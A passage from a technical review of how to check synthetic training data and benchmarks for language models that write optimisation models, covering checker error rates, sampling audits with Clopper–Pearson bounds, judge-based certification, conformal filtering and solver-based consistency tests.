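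*OptiMind* provides evidence that modelling errors often follow patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly swapped inflows and outflows, omitted capacity constraints and required whole numbers where the description did not. If the language model that writes the answers and the one being trained both make these errors, the model being trained will often be able to produce the same wrong answers.

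*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how accurate a checker must be for training to succeed. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on

J = s − f,

the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. If J is positive, errors mainly slow learning down. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced the change at J = 0.

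The judges that Li and Hai tested on optimisation models all had a positive J, from about 0.34 to 0.82. However, a checker with a positive J overall can still have a negative J on one type of problem. Suppose a checker has s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 overall, but on delivery-routing problems it accepts 90% of models without subtour elimination constraints and only 60% of correct models. J is −0.3 for those problems, so training could teach the language model to omit those constraints even as its accuracy on other problems improved.

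### How wrong test answers distort comparisons

Errors in a benchmark can hide the benefit of cleaner training data or exaggerate it. Suppose that a share e of the test answers is wrong. If a language model solves a share a of the problems with right answers and reproduces a share m of the wrong answers, its measured accuracy is

(1 − e)a + em.

In an illustrative benchmark, 30% of the answers are wrong. A model trained on the original data solves 70% of the problems and one trained on cleaned data solves 80%, so the true gain is 10 points. The measured gain depends on which model reproduces the benchmark's mistakes.

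| Wrong test answers reproduced | Original data | Cleaned data | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None by either model | 49% | 56% | 7 points |
| 40% by the model trained on original data | 61% | 56% | −5 points |
| 40% by the model trained on cleaned data | 49% | 68% | 19 points |

The second case could arise if the original training data and the benchmark share a mistake, such as the missing subtour constraints. The third could arise if the same people correct both the training and test data and misread some descriptions in the same way.

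Correcting a benchmark can greatly change a model's scores. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B, using the same method, scored 40% to 60% on the original versions of their three benchmarks and 70% to 90% on the corrected ones. They also tested several language models on versions of MAMO ComplexLP that other groups had corrected independently. The scores below are for one attempt without hints.

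| Language model | Corrected by Zhang and colleagues | Corrected for SIRL | Corrected by Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 72.6% | 65.8% |
| SIRL-Gurobi32B | 63.8% | 53.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0% | 60.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned on cleaned data | 85.8% | 79.8% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 beats SIRL-Gurobi32B by 24 points on one version of the benchmark and loses to it by 17 on another. The versions may differ in which problems they include as well as in their answers, but the reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on who corrected the benchmark.

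The benefit of fine-tuning on cleaned data is more stable. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 20.7, 19.4 and 17.1 points on the three versions, so the gain does not depend on the OptiMind group's own test answers. On four versions of IndustryOR, the gains were only 2.7 to 4.8 points. All these gains are relative to the model before fine-tuning. The comparison between original and cleaned training data used only the OptiMind versions of the benchmarks, so it has not been tested against independent answers.

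### Do models improve on imperfect data anyway?

There is good evidence that language models trained on imperfect data still improve. Xiao and colleagues tested ORLM, an 8B model trained on OR-Instruct's data, on their cleaned versions of the seven benchmarks. Although a quarter or more of its training items were probably wrong, ORLM beat GPT-4o with a standard prompt on all seven, by 1.8 to 20.1 points. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on uncleaned data, first with example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from about 25% to 49%.

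These results show that a dataset can be useful despite its errors, but they do not rule out harm, because cleaner data might have produced a larger gain. An improvement also does not prove that the recorded answers are right. Plesner and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were incorrect, and a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that errors do reduce performance.

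The effect may also depend on how capable the language model is before training. Qwen3-8B initially solved about a quarter of the problems, so it could learn a lot from mostly correct data. GPT-OSS-20B initially solved 68.2%, and training it on original data reduced its accuracy to 57.9%. A strong model has less to gain from the correct items and can lose accuracy by imitating the wrong ones, so a dataset that improved an 8B model in 2024 could make a more capable model worse. The two models were also trained on different data with different methods, which could explain part of the contrast.

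## Can a pipeline with a language-model checker give an error bound?

A pipeline can give an error bound, but only if experts label some of its items. The checker's verdicts alone are not enough, however many there are. Experts can inspect a sample of the accepted items or use labelled items to measure how often the checker is wrong. In both cases the bound covers only the items the sample represents.

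### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Pipeline builders usually report how many items pass. Step-Opt-Instruct kept about 53% of its attempts, and Lu and colleagues found that OptMATH's value matching accepted 61.56% of problems in a test on 500. Such a figure depends on three unknowns, the share of correct items p and the checker's two acceptance rates:

acceptance rate = ps + (1 − p)f.

Many combinations give the same result. In the table, s is 0.95 and the checker accepts 72.5% of items in every row.

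| Correct before the check (p) | False acceptance rate (f) | Wrong share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.763 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34.5% |
| 0 | 0.725 | 100% |

Checking a million more items would measure the 72.5% more precisely, but it would not favour one row over another.

Asking the language model how confident it is does not solve the problem, because its confidence must also be checked against the truth. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared the two for tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

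### Auditing a random sample

Experts can estimate a dataset's error rate directly by checking a random sample. If a share e of the items is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. Experts who find no errors in 299 randomly chosen items can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

When the experts find k errors, the upper limit is the value of e at which k or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

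Σ C(n, j) eʲ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself, with no bell-curve approximation.

| Items audited | No errors found | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

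The error bound from a sample hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A sample of 299 items gives nearly the same bound for a dataset of 200,000 items as for one of 4,464. The training sets that Zhang and colleagues considered too large for exhaustive manual review can therefore still be audited by sampling.

The calculation is also valid however the pipeline produced the items, even if faults spread from seed to seed or the checker consistently misses some kinds of fault, because its only source of chance is the random choice of items. The sample must come from the final list of accepted items, and every item must have the same chance of selection.

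A low error bound for the whole dataset doesn't rule out a high error rate in a rare type of problem. If a tenth of the items are delivery-routing problems, a sample of 299 will contain about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 9.5% of the routing problems are wrong. If 9.5% of them were wrong and every other item were correct, the overall error rate would still be only 0.95%.

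Bounding the error rate separately for each type requires many inspections. OptMATH has 53 generators, so showing an error rate below 1% for each would take 53 error-free samples of 299 items, or 15,847 inspections. For all 53 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each sample would need 694 items, for a total of 36,782.

### OptMATH's audit

Lu and colleagues manually checked a random 1% of OptMATH and found 99.6% of the sample correct. They do not give the sample size with this result, but OptMATH has about 150,000 items made by back-translation and 50,000 altered ones, and *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) also puts the released training set at 200,000. The sample would therefore have been about 2,000 items, with about eight errors.

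The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for eight errors in 2,000 is 0.72%. If the audit covered only the 150,000 back-translated items, it found about six errors in 1,500, and the limit is 0.79%. Either way, the error rate is below 0.8% with 95% confidence, provided the sample was random and the auditors' judgements were right.

The audit gives much weaker error bounds for parts of the dataset than for the whole. A sample of 2,000 contains about 38 items per generator if the types are equally common. Even with no errors in those 38 items, the upper limit on the error rate for that type is 7.6%. The altered items are a particular concern because they passed a weaker test. If all eight errors were among the roughly 500 altered items in the sample, the error rate for those items would be 1.6%.

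Wang and colleagues sampled 500 OptMATH items for *OR-PRM* and found at least 16% wrong, or about 80 items. An error rate of 0.8% would produce about four. Chance cannot explain this difference, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

Lu and colleagues call their measure "equivalence accuracy", which suggests that the auditors compared the description with the two versions of the model. An auditor doing this might pass an incomplete description if both versions filled the gap in the same way. But neither group explains its criteria in enough detail to establish what the auditors compared.

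### Auditors' own mistakes

The formula treats the auditors' judgements as the truth. If they miss a share m of the faulty items, the audit bounds only the errors they can see, which is e(1 − m). Finding nothing in 299 items then shows that

e < 1% / (1 − m).

Auditors who miss half of the faults can therefore claim only that the fault rate is below 2%. Missed faults alone are unlikely to explain the two OptMATH results, because Lu and colleagues' auditors would have had to miss about 97% of the faults.

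Flagging correct items by mistake is less dangerous, because it only makes the bound higher than necessary. But experts disagree about what counts as an error, especially when a description is ambiguous, as the reviews of MAMO ComplexLP showed. Auditors should therefore state their standard of correctness and how they handled ambiguous items.

A pipeline builder can measure the auditors' miss rate, m, by hiding items with known faults in the sample. If the builder hides 59 such items and the auditors catch them all, m is below 5% with 95% confidence, and the 1% bound rises only to about 1.05%. This adjusted bound has 90% confidence, because either the original bound or the bound on m could be wrong. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

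### Correcting a judge with labelled items

Expert labels cost more than a language model's verdicts, so several methods use a few labels to get more information from many verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an error rate is below a chosen limit α. Experts label a small set, a language-model judge reviews the same set, and comparing the results gives estimates of s and f. The judge then reviews a much larger unlabelled set.

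To bound the errors in a finished dataset this way, a pipeline needs a judge other than its own checker, which has already accepted every item. If exactly α of the items were wrong, the new judge would reject a share

q = α(1 − f) + (1 − α)(1 − s).

With the illustrative rates s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 and a limit of 5%, q is 8.75%. If the judge rejects clearly fewer items than that, the error rate must be below 5%. A dataset with 2% errors, for example, would have a rejection rate of 6.5%.

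Since s and f are only estimates, Feng and colleagues require a safety margin. They certify the dataset if the rejection rate is below

q − 1.645 × √[ q(1 − q)/N + α²f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − α)²s(1 − s)/n₀ ].

N is the number of items that only the judge reviewed, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct items in the labelled set. The terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the rejection rate, f and s. Judging more items reduces only the term with N, and reducing the others requires more expert labels.

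Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of false certification is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. The guarantee is therefore approximate for any particular sample size, which is slightly weaker than the finite-sample control they describe. They also note that it may lose precision when failures are rare.

When a dataset is clean, f is hard to estimate because few items are wrong. If 1% of items are wrong, a labelled set of 299 contains about three of them. If the judge rejects all three, the estimate of f is 0 and so is its uncertainty term, even though three items are too few to show that the judge rejects every wrong item. Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson limits for such cases.

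One of the paper's own examples shows how a small labelled set can mislead. The method tested whether a classifier's error rate was below 30%, when it was actually 41%. In a labelled set of 25 items, the judge rejected all eight wrong items and nine of the 17 correct ones. At those rates, the judge should reject 67% of the outputs of a classifier with a 30% error rate. It rejected only 44.7% of the large set, so the method wrongly certified the classifier, because the labelled sample had greatly overstated the judge's false alarm rate. A direct audit of the same 25 items found 32% wrong and correctly did not certify the classifier.

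Feng and colleagues also derive when the judge helps. For large samples, their test detects a good dataset more often than a direct audit of the same labelled items if

(s − f)² > [ α²f(1 − f)/e + (1 − α)²s(1 − s)/(1 − e) ] / [ e(1 − e) ].

With the illustrative judge, a 5% limit and a true error rate of 2%, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 3.25, so the direct audit is better. The direct audit would still be better even if the judge never rejected a correct item. With a 25% limit and a true error rate of 20%, the right side falls to 0.52 and the judge helps slightly. The method is therefore better suited to showing that a poor dataset's error rate is below a loose limit than to showing that a good dataset has almost no errors.

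Experiments on toxic-comment classification and the safety of chatbot answers agreed with the theory. False certifications stayed near the intended 5%, and using the judge worked better than the direct audit when the judge was accurate enough. An alternative called prediction-powered inference usually did even better. It measures the average difference between verdicts and expert labels on the labelled items, then uses it to correct the verdicts on the rest.

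### Conformal filtering of generated data

Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that also holds for new examples of the same kind. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to filter generated data. Its pipeline generates several variants of each original item, and an inexpensive scorer rates them all. A trusted evaluator also rates the variants of a random subset of the originals, called the calibration set.

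For each original in the calibration set, the method finds the lowest score threshold that would exclude every bad variant. With 99 originals, it could then use the 90th smallest of these thresholds. The threshold needed for a new original of the same kind is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks relative to those 99, so the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of excluding all of the new original's bad variants. The user can also allow a fixed number of bad variants per original.

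This guarantee limits bad variants per original, which is different from an error bound on the dataset. Suppose a pipeline makes five variants of each of 100 workshop-style problems. The filter keeps one correct variant for each of 90 problems, and all five variants, all wrong, for each of the other ten. The filter meets its 90% target, but 50 of the 140 accepted variants, or 36%, are wrong.

A single threshold may be too strict for some kinds of problem and too lenient for others, so Wu, Jeong and colleagues also adapt the threshold to each original, using calibration examples similar to it. No method can guarantee a success rate for every individual case without further assumptions, so the adaptive version guarantees one only on average across similar items. The guaranteed rate differs from the target by an amount that users can estimate.

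In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote five extra sentences for each of 853 descriptions of medical symptoms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all the sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the trusted evaluator for 500 of them. The guarantee therefore concerned agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any mistake the two Gemini models shared would count as a correct verdict.

Training on the filtered text improved precision, recall and F1 by up to three percentage points across three text-classification tasks, compared with using no generated text. Unfiltered text helped in only one of the three tasks.

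The version with one threshold did less well in an image experiment. Over five runs, test accuracy averaged 78.6% without generated images, 82.3% with the adaptive filter and 76.3% with the single threshold. The runs varied considerably, but the averages show that a filter can have a statistical guarantee without improving the trained model.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge decline to give a verdict. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the method calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". The method accepts only verdicts with uncertainty below a threshold. To set the threshold, it tries different values on labelled items and computes the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the rate of wrong verdicts for each. It then chooses the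 value that keeps the most verdicts while this limit stays within the target.

If the judge is too uncertain, it gets three web search results and tries again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The proof does not depend on web search, so a pipeline for optimisation problems could use a solver's output instead.

The target limits the share of all confident verdicts that are wrong, whether they are acceptances or rejections. The share of wrong items in the resulting dataset can be higher. For example, if a judge gives 1,000 confident verdicts, 5% are wrong, and all 50 mistakes are among its 200 acceptances, then a quarter of the accepted items are wrong. A pipeline can avoid this by counting only acceptances when it sets the threshold, so that the Clopper–Pearson limit applies to the share of accepted items that are wrong.

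Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on four question-answering benchmarks. The average share of wrong verdicts was at or below the target in every configuration. This is encouraging, but it does not establish the method's guarantee, which is that the share stays at or below the target in at least 95% of calibrations. Another language model produced the correctness labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

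Strict targets left few usable verdicts. When Qwen3-14B judged answers by Qwen3-8B, it could keep the following shares of its verdicts:

| Target for wrong verdicts | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches through many pairs and picks the best. With 1,000 labelled items there can be a million pairs, and some will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a conservative version that divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. For a target of 5% wrong verdicts, a single fixed pair requires at least 59 labelled items with no wrong verdicts, while the conservative version requires at least 328 for a million pairs.

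For a single threshold, Kotte starts the search at the strictest value and relaxes it step by step, stopping at the first value that fails the test. Because a failure ends the search, no correction for the number of values tested is necessary.

### Targets that no filter can certify

Filtering has a minimum cost that better statistics cannot remove. Kotte proves that if a share μ of items is wrong and the target is α, any filter that meets the target must discard at least

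(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The formula describes a perfect filter, which discards only wrong items. If 300 of 1,000 generated problems are wrong, reaching 5% means discarding at least 264. Real filters also discard correct items and so must remove more. If the checker's scores are unrelated to correctness, the only way to guarantee the target is to discard everything.

Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, using strict target error rates of up to 20%. Kotte certified 51 combinations with the simplest statistical bound, 72 with one that accounts for variation in the errors, and 80 (11.2%) with one based on a sequence of bets. Most of the failures were on tasks where the model's error rate was already above the target, so improving the generator would help more than sharpening the bound. In the main run, none of the certified combinations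 exceeded its target on the test data.

The certificates usually failed on different data. In 16 trials, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14. A method that adjusts the threshold as results arrive also failed in 14.

Kotte proves that this weakness is unavoidable when a system learns whether items are correct only for those it has released. If the data can change arbitrarily, a new kind of item can pass the checker despite being wrong, and the system will release it before receiving any feedback. A monitor that also learned whether withheld items were correct met the target in all 16 trials by releasing only items it could certify.

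Unlike a system that must answer users immediately, a data pipeline can finish a batch, have experts audit a random sample, and release the batch only if the result is good enough. The audit then covers any change that occurred during generation.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Using several checkers gives more information than using one. If three checkers judge the same items, their verdicts form eight patterns, such as "accept, accept, reject". The frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns: p, and the rates s and f for each checker. If the checkers' mistakes are independent among correct items and among wrong items, we can usually solve for all seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene introduced this approach in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers.

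*OptiHive* (Bouscary and Amin, 2026) applies the idea to optimisation. For each problem description, a language model writes many candidate programs, sets of input values, and tests that check whether a solution is feasible and has the stated objective value. OptiHive runs every program on every set of inputs and applies every test to the solutions. It then removes components that crash or give unreadable output, estimates how reliable each remaining program is, and selects the best.

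The statistical model has hidden variables for whether each set of inputs has a feasible solution and whether each program's solution is valid. Expectation–maximisation estimates these variables from the current error rates, updates the error rates from those estimates, and repeats. It may stop at an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

The verdicts alone support two opposite interpretations equally well, because swapping "valid" and "invalid" throughout gives the same data. Bouscary and Amin resolve this by assuming that tests rarely reject a feasible solution. They allow some solutions to be harder to test than others, so the tests need not be fully independent. But they still assume that the programs' results are independent once it is known whether the inputs have a feasible solution.

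The assumption that checkers err independently fails when they share a misunderstanding. In an extreme case, 70% of items are correct and three checkers accept all of them. The checkers also accept half of the wrong items, because all three misread the same phrase. They agree on every item and accept 85% of them, so a model that assumes independence would give an estimate of 85% correct items and no checker errors. In fact, 17.6% of the accepted items are wrong.

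OptiHive is still effective at choosing programs. On a delivery-routing problem in which vehicles must avoid obstacles, a single attempt by OpenAI's o3 was optimal 5% of the time. OptiHive raised this to 92.1% by choosing among 50 programs, using 50 sets of inputs and 50 tests. On a scheduling problem with moving clients, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate from 3% to 64.1%, but only to 19.7% when a weaker model wrote the tests.

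These results measure how often OptiHive selects the right program, which requires only a good ranking, so they do not show that its estimated error rates are accurate. Bouscary and Amin observe that on hard problems many programs can agree on a wrong solution while the few correct ones look like outliers, and that adding more programs can then make the selection worse. The estimates can help in choosing which items to audit, but an error bound would require checking them against labels.

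### When a guarantee lapses

Each guarantee depends on something staying the same after the experts have done their work.

| Method | What must stay the same | A change that ends the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct audit | The list of items from which the sample came | Adding new items or selecting the hardest ones |
| *Noisy but Valid* | The judge, its prompt and the kinds of correct and wrong items | A generator whose faults are harder to detect |
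| Conformal filtering | The originals, the generator and the scorer | Using accepted variants as new originals |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | The judge, its prompt, the thresholds and the mix of items | Harder problems or different evidence for the second attempt |
| OptiHive | Gives estimates without a bound | Programs or tests that share a mistake |

A new generator can invalidate a measured false acceptance rate. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and f rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because the new faults are harder to detect, the checker still accepts 72.5% of items, but the share of wrong items in the dataset rises from 8.3% to 34.5%. A team that monitors only the acceptance rate will not notice the change. Making problems harder can have the same effect even if the generator and checker do not change.

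A new prompt also requires new labels. Feng and colleagues tested one judge with three prompt configurations and found different error rates for each. They also warn that using the same labelled items to choose the best judge and to measure its error rates makes false certification more likely, so each step needs its own labels.

Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, when many of the results had changed, and kept the old thresholds. The average share of wrong verdicts still stayed below the target on both benchmarks they tested. This is evidence about only one kind of change, and the original proof does not cover it.

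A direct audit does not cover items added later. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* used OptMATH items as seeds for new problems, and the 99.6% result does not extend to those problems. Filtering after the audit can also raise the error rate, for example by removing easy items that are mostly correct.

The same applies to changes made in response to an audit. If experts find three errors in 299 items and the team adjusts its filter until those three disappear, the remaining sample has no errors, but it no longer represents the dataset, which may still contain similar errors. The team needs a new random sample from the revised dataset.

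Fresh samples are not enough if the team keeps trying until one is clean. A dataset with 1% errors has about a 5% chance of passing an audit of 299 items. If a team produces ten such datasets, audits each one and publishes the first to pass, it has about a 40% chance of publishing one. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team would have to set a limit of ten attempts in advance and find no errors in 528 items from the dataset it publishes.

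Extending an audit after a bad result has a similar effect. An audit planned from the start with 473 items can include one error and still show a rate below 1%. But a team that first looks at 299 items, and continues to 473 only if it finds one error, has two chances to pass. Its chance of passing a dataset with a 1% error rate is 7.6% instead of 5%.

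## What can tests run through a solver prove?

Tests run through a solver can prove that a particular optimisation model is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer, whereas a statistical bound describes a dataset as a whole. Each test changes a number in the problem, solves the model again and compares the two results. Li and Hai built sound tests by working out which results are impossible for a faithful model.

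### The roles of the numbers

Each number in a problem description has a role that the text usually makes clear. "150 hours of labour" is a capacity, and "at least 20 tables" is a requirement. Li and Hai use six roles. Each role determines where the number belongs in the model and how the best result can change when the number rises.

| Role | Example | Best result when the number rises |
|---|---|---|
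| Capacity | 150 hours of labour | Same or better |
| Requirement | At least 20 tables | Same or worse |
| Rate | Two hours of labour per table | Same or worse, if the constraint is an upper limit |
| Reward | $30 profit per table | Same or better |
| Cost | Sodium in a bowl of salmon | Same or worse |
| Ratio | Eggs for at most 40% of meals | Same or better, if the ratio is an upper limit |

The direction tests check the last column. Suppose a language model reverses the workshop's labour constraint, so that the workshop must use at least 150 hours. The faulty optimisation model returns $2,600, from 60 tables and 40 chairs. Raising the 150 to 180 makes the model infeasible, because no plan that meets the other limits uses more than 160 hours. Extra capacity cannot worsen the result of a faithful model, so this model must be wrong.

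The proof compares the plans available before and after the change. Raising a capacity keeps every old plan and may add new ones, so the best plan cannot get worse. Raising the hours needed per table can only remove plans. Because quantities are never negative, raising a cost cannot make any plan cheaper, so the minimum cost cannot fall. These arguments hold whether or not fractions are allowed.

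The direction tests cannot show that a constraint is missing, because changing a number that the model never uses leaves the result the same, and an unchanged result always passes.

The curvature test checks for diminishing returns. With 120, 150 and 180 hours of labour, the workshop can earn at most $2,200, $2,500 and $2,600, so the first 30 extra hours add $300 and the next 30 add $100. A larger gain from the second 30 hours than from the first would be impossible in a faithful model that allows fractions. The best plan for 120 hours is 20 tables and 80 chairs, and the best for 180 is 60 tables and 40 chairs. The average of these plans, 40 tables and 60 chairs, needs 140 hours and earns $2,400. The workshop can therefore follow it with 150 hours, so the optimum for 150 hours must be at least $2,400.

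The average of two whole-number plans may include half a table, so Li and Hai allow fractions whenever they run this test. If the test fails, the number does not act as a simple limit, perhaps because it is a coefficient in the model.

### Setting a capacity to zero

Finding a missing constraint requires a more extreme change. If the sales limit is 0 and the workshop owes 20 tables, a faithful model becomes infeasible, but the model that omits the limit still returns $2,500.

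Setting a capacity to zero does not always make a problem infeasible. Li and Hai therefore try the change on a reference model first, and use the test only if the reference model becomes infeasible. The test is sound because a faithful model always allows the same plans as the reference model, so a change that makes the reference model infeasible must make a faithful model infeasible too.

In the workshop example, the customer's order makes the test work for all three capacities. With no storage or no labour, the workshop cannot make the 20 tables either. A similar test raises a requirement to a huge value. If the order were for a million tables, a faithful model would be infeasible, but a model that omits the order would still return a profit.

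Without the customer's order, the test would not apply to the sales limit. The workshop could make 100 chairs and no tables, so the reference model would remain feasible.

### Making an option too expensive

Another test checks whether the model includes a drawback, such as the sodium in eggs. The test sets the sodium figure enormously high, solves the model, and compares the result with the optimum when eggs are fixed at zero. The two should match, because the best diet would then contain no eggs. If the model omits the sodium in eggs, its solution will still include them and the two results will differ.

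This test is sound because the best egg-free diet is available at any sodium figure, and any diet with eggs becomes worse than it once the figure is high enough. The two optima are therefore exactly equal beyond some finite value.

Profits work differently, because removing the profit on an item does not always remove the item. If the workshop could sell chairs only in sets with tables, it would keep making tables even if they earned nothing. For maximisation problems, Li and Hai instead raise the amount of resources an item needs. If a chair took a million hours to make, the workshop would make only tables, and its profit would be $1,800. If a program had the original one hour per chair typed directly into its constraint, it would ignore the change and still return $2,500.

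In practice, whoever runs the test must choose how large a number to use. Li and Hai solve the model at two very large values and accept it if the results are close enough to the expected limit. This can reject a faithful model whose costs are extremely far apart. They built examples to find where these rejections begin, and every faithful model beyond that point failed until they used larger values. The implemented test is therefore sound only if its values are large enough for the data.

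For problems that minimise a total, such as the sodium in a diet, a related test sets every requirement to zero. With no calories or protein to reach, the dieter can eat nothing, so the minimum sodium must be zero. A model that wrongly adds a constant to the objective fails the test.

### Swapping interchangeable items

The exchange test can catch errors that tests of a single number miss. In a simpler workshop with no sales limit and no customer's order, tables and chairs each have a profit and a labour time. Swapping both numbers between the two products only exchanges their names, so the best profit must stay at $2,500.

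Suppose the profit on tables is ten times too large in the model. The model returns $22,500, from 75 tables. After the swap it returns $20,000, from 100 tables, so it fails the swap test. It would still pass the direction tests, because its optimum rises whenever the profit on tables rises.

The test requires the two items to appear in the model in the same way, so it does not apply to the original workshop, where only tables have a sales limit and an order.

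Some other tests don't need roles. For example, a test can check that deleting a constraint never makes the optimum worse. This holds for every mixed-integer linear programme, whether or not it matches its description, so a failure reveals a problem in the surrounding code, such as a program that reads the wrong value from the solver.

### ReLoop's threshold test

*ReLoop*, by Lian and colleagues, tested optimisation models in a similar way earlier in 2026, but used thresholds instead of proofs. A language model lists up to ten constraints and ten objective terms that the description requires, and the number that controls each. ReLoop then multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100, a cost by 0.001 or a revenue by 100, and solves the model again. If the optimum changes by less than 5%, ReLoop reports that the constraint or term is probably missing and has the language model repair the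 code. It records changes of 5% to 30% as uncertain. A larger change counts as a pass, as does infeasibility when the test concerns a constraint.

These tests and repairs raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on MAMO ComplexLP from 75.4% to 79.8%. They corrected 11 answers and made two correct ones wrong. On RetailOpt-190, a set of harder retail problems that Lian and colleagues wrote, strict accuracy stayed at 31.1%. Most of the remaining errors there came from formulations with the wrong overall structure, whose results can still change plausibly when a number changes.

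One of ReLoop's safeguards may also prevent useful repairs. It restores the old code if a repair changes the optimum by more than 4%. With 180 hours of labour, adding the workshop's missing sales limit lowers the optimal profit from $2,800 to $2,600, a change of about 7%. Under the rule as described, ReLoop would undo this correct repair.

The 5% threshold also causes false alarms, because a faithful model can contain a limit that does not affect the optimum. Li and Hai give the example of a bakery choosing among three depots to supply four stores. The best plan uses only the Brook and Carle depots and costs $2,760. Reducing the capacity of the third depot, Aston, from 260 crates to 0.26 does not change the plan or its cost, so the test flags the model even though it is faithful.

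No threshold makes this test both sound and useful, as a small example from Li and Hai shows. A buyer needs at least one unit in total from two suppliers, who both charge $1 per unit. The buyer can take at most 500 units from one supplier and at most 1,000 altogether. The minimum cost is $1. Multiplying the overall limit by 0.001 reduces it to one unit, which is still enough, so the minimum cost does not change. With any threshold above zero, the test flags this model even though it is faithful. If the threshold is zero, the test never flags anything, because no change is smaller than zero.

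Setting the limit to exactly zero helps because the buyer can then buy nothing, which makes a faithful model infeasible but leaves a model without the overall limit feasible. A smaller multiplier above zero does not help, since the same example works with larger limits.

In *ORSMT*, Zhang and colleagues found that ReLoop often could not run its threshold tests, which gave a decision on only 803 of 18,204 outputs. Of the 1,905 outputs whose program provably did not match the written model, the tests flagged 324, passed 51 and gave no decision on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because ReLoop checks for requirements missing from the program, not for differences between the program and the written model.

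### OptiLoop's negotiation tests

Some optimisation models must be solved together with others. A supplier and a retailer, for example, might agree on an order without sharing their private costs. Each solves its own model and proposes an order, a coordinator adjusts the prices attached to the proposals, and they repeat this until the proposals agree.

*OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) tests a generated model by running a short negotiation between it and a trusted model. One check is whether the planned quantity moves in the right direction when the coordinator offers a positive price for it, much as in a direction test. Others test for plans that order nothing, proposals that never converge, and costs that appear in the data but not in the code. A language model then uses the evidence to repair the code or the formulation.

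On 40 new scenarios, the full system matched the reference objective in 93.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% for a method that checked each model only in isolation. The full system also reused lessons from earlier problems, so the tests may not account for the whole gain. Xu and colleagues define correctness as behaving properly with the coordinator and trusted model they used, so a model that passes could still fail with different ones. Several of the checks also give only warning signs.

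### Results on planted faults

Li and Hai tested their method on 326 optimisation models built from the expert annotations of NL4Opt problems. They also made 6,947 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Their tests flagged none of the 326 original models, while their own version of ReLoop's threshold test flagged 54.9% of them.

The 0% result follows from the proofs, so the experiment mainly checks that the program implements the tests correctly. Some of these "faithful" models may not match their descriptions, since the annotated model is inconsistent with the published answer for 18 of 207 NL4Opt test problems.

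The table shows how often each method flagged the faulty copies. "With a reference" means the tests could use the annotated model to decide when they applied. "Without a reference" means they had only the roles of the numbers and the model under test.

| Planted fault | With a reference | Without a reference | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
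| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Objective term omitted | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximise and minimise confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Rates of two items swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Limit typed in as a fixed number | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Coefficient typed in as a fixed number | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
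| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The threshold test flags more faults of most kinds, but it also flags more than half of the faithful models. The last two changes are harmless, and the test flags models with those changes exactly as often as the originals.

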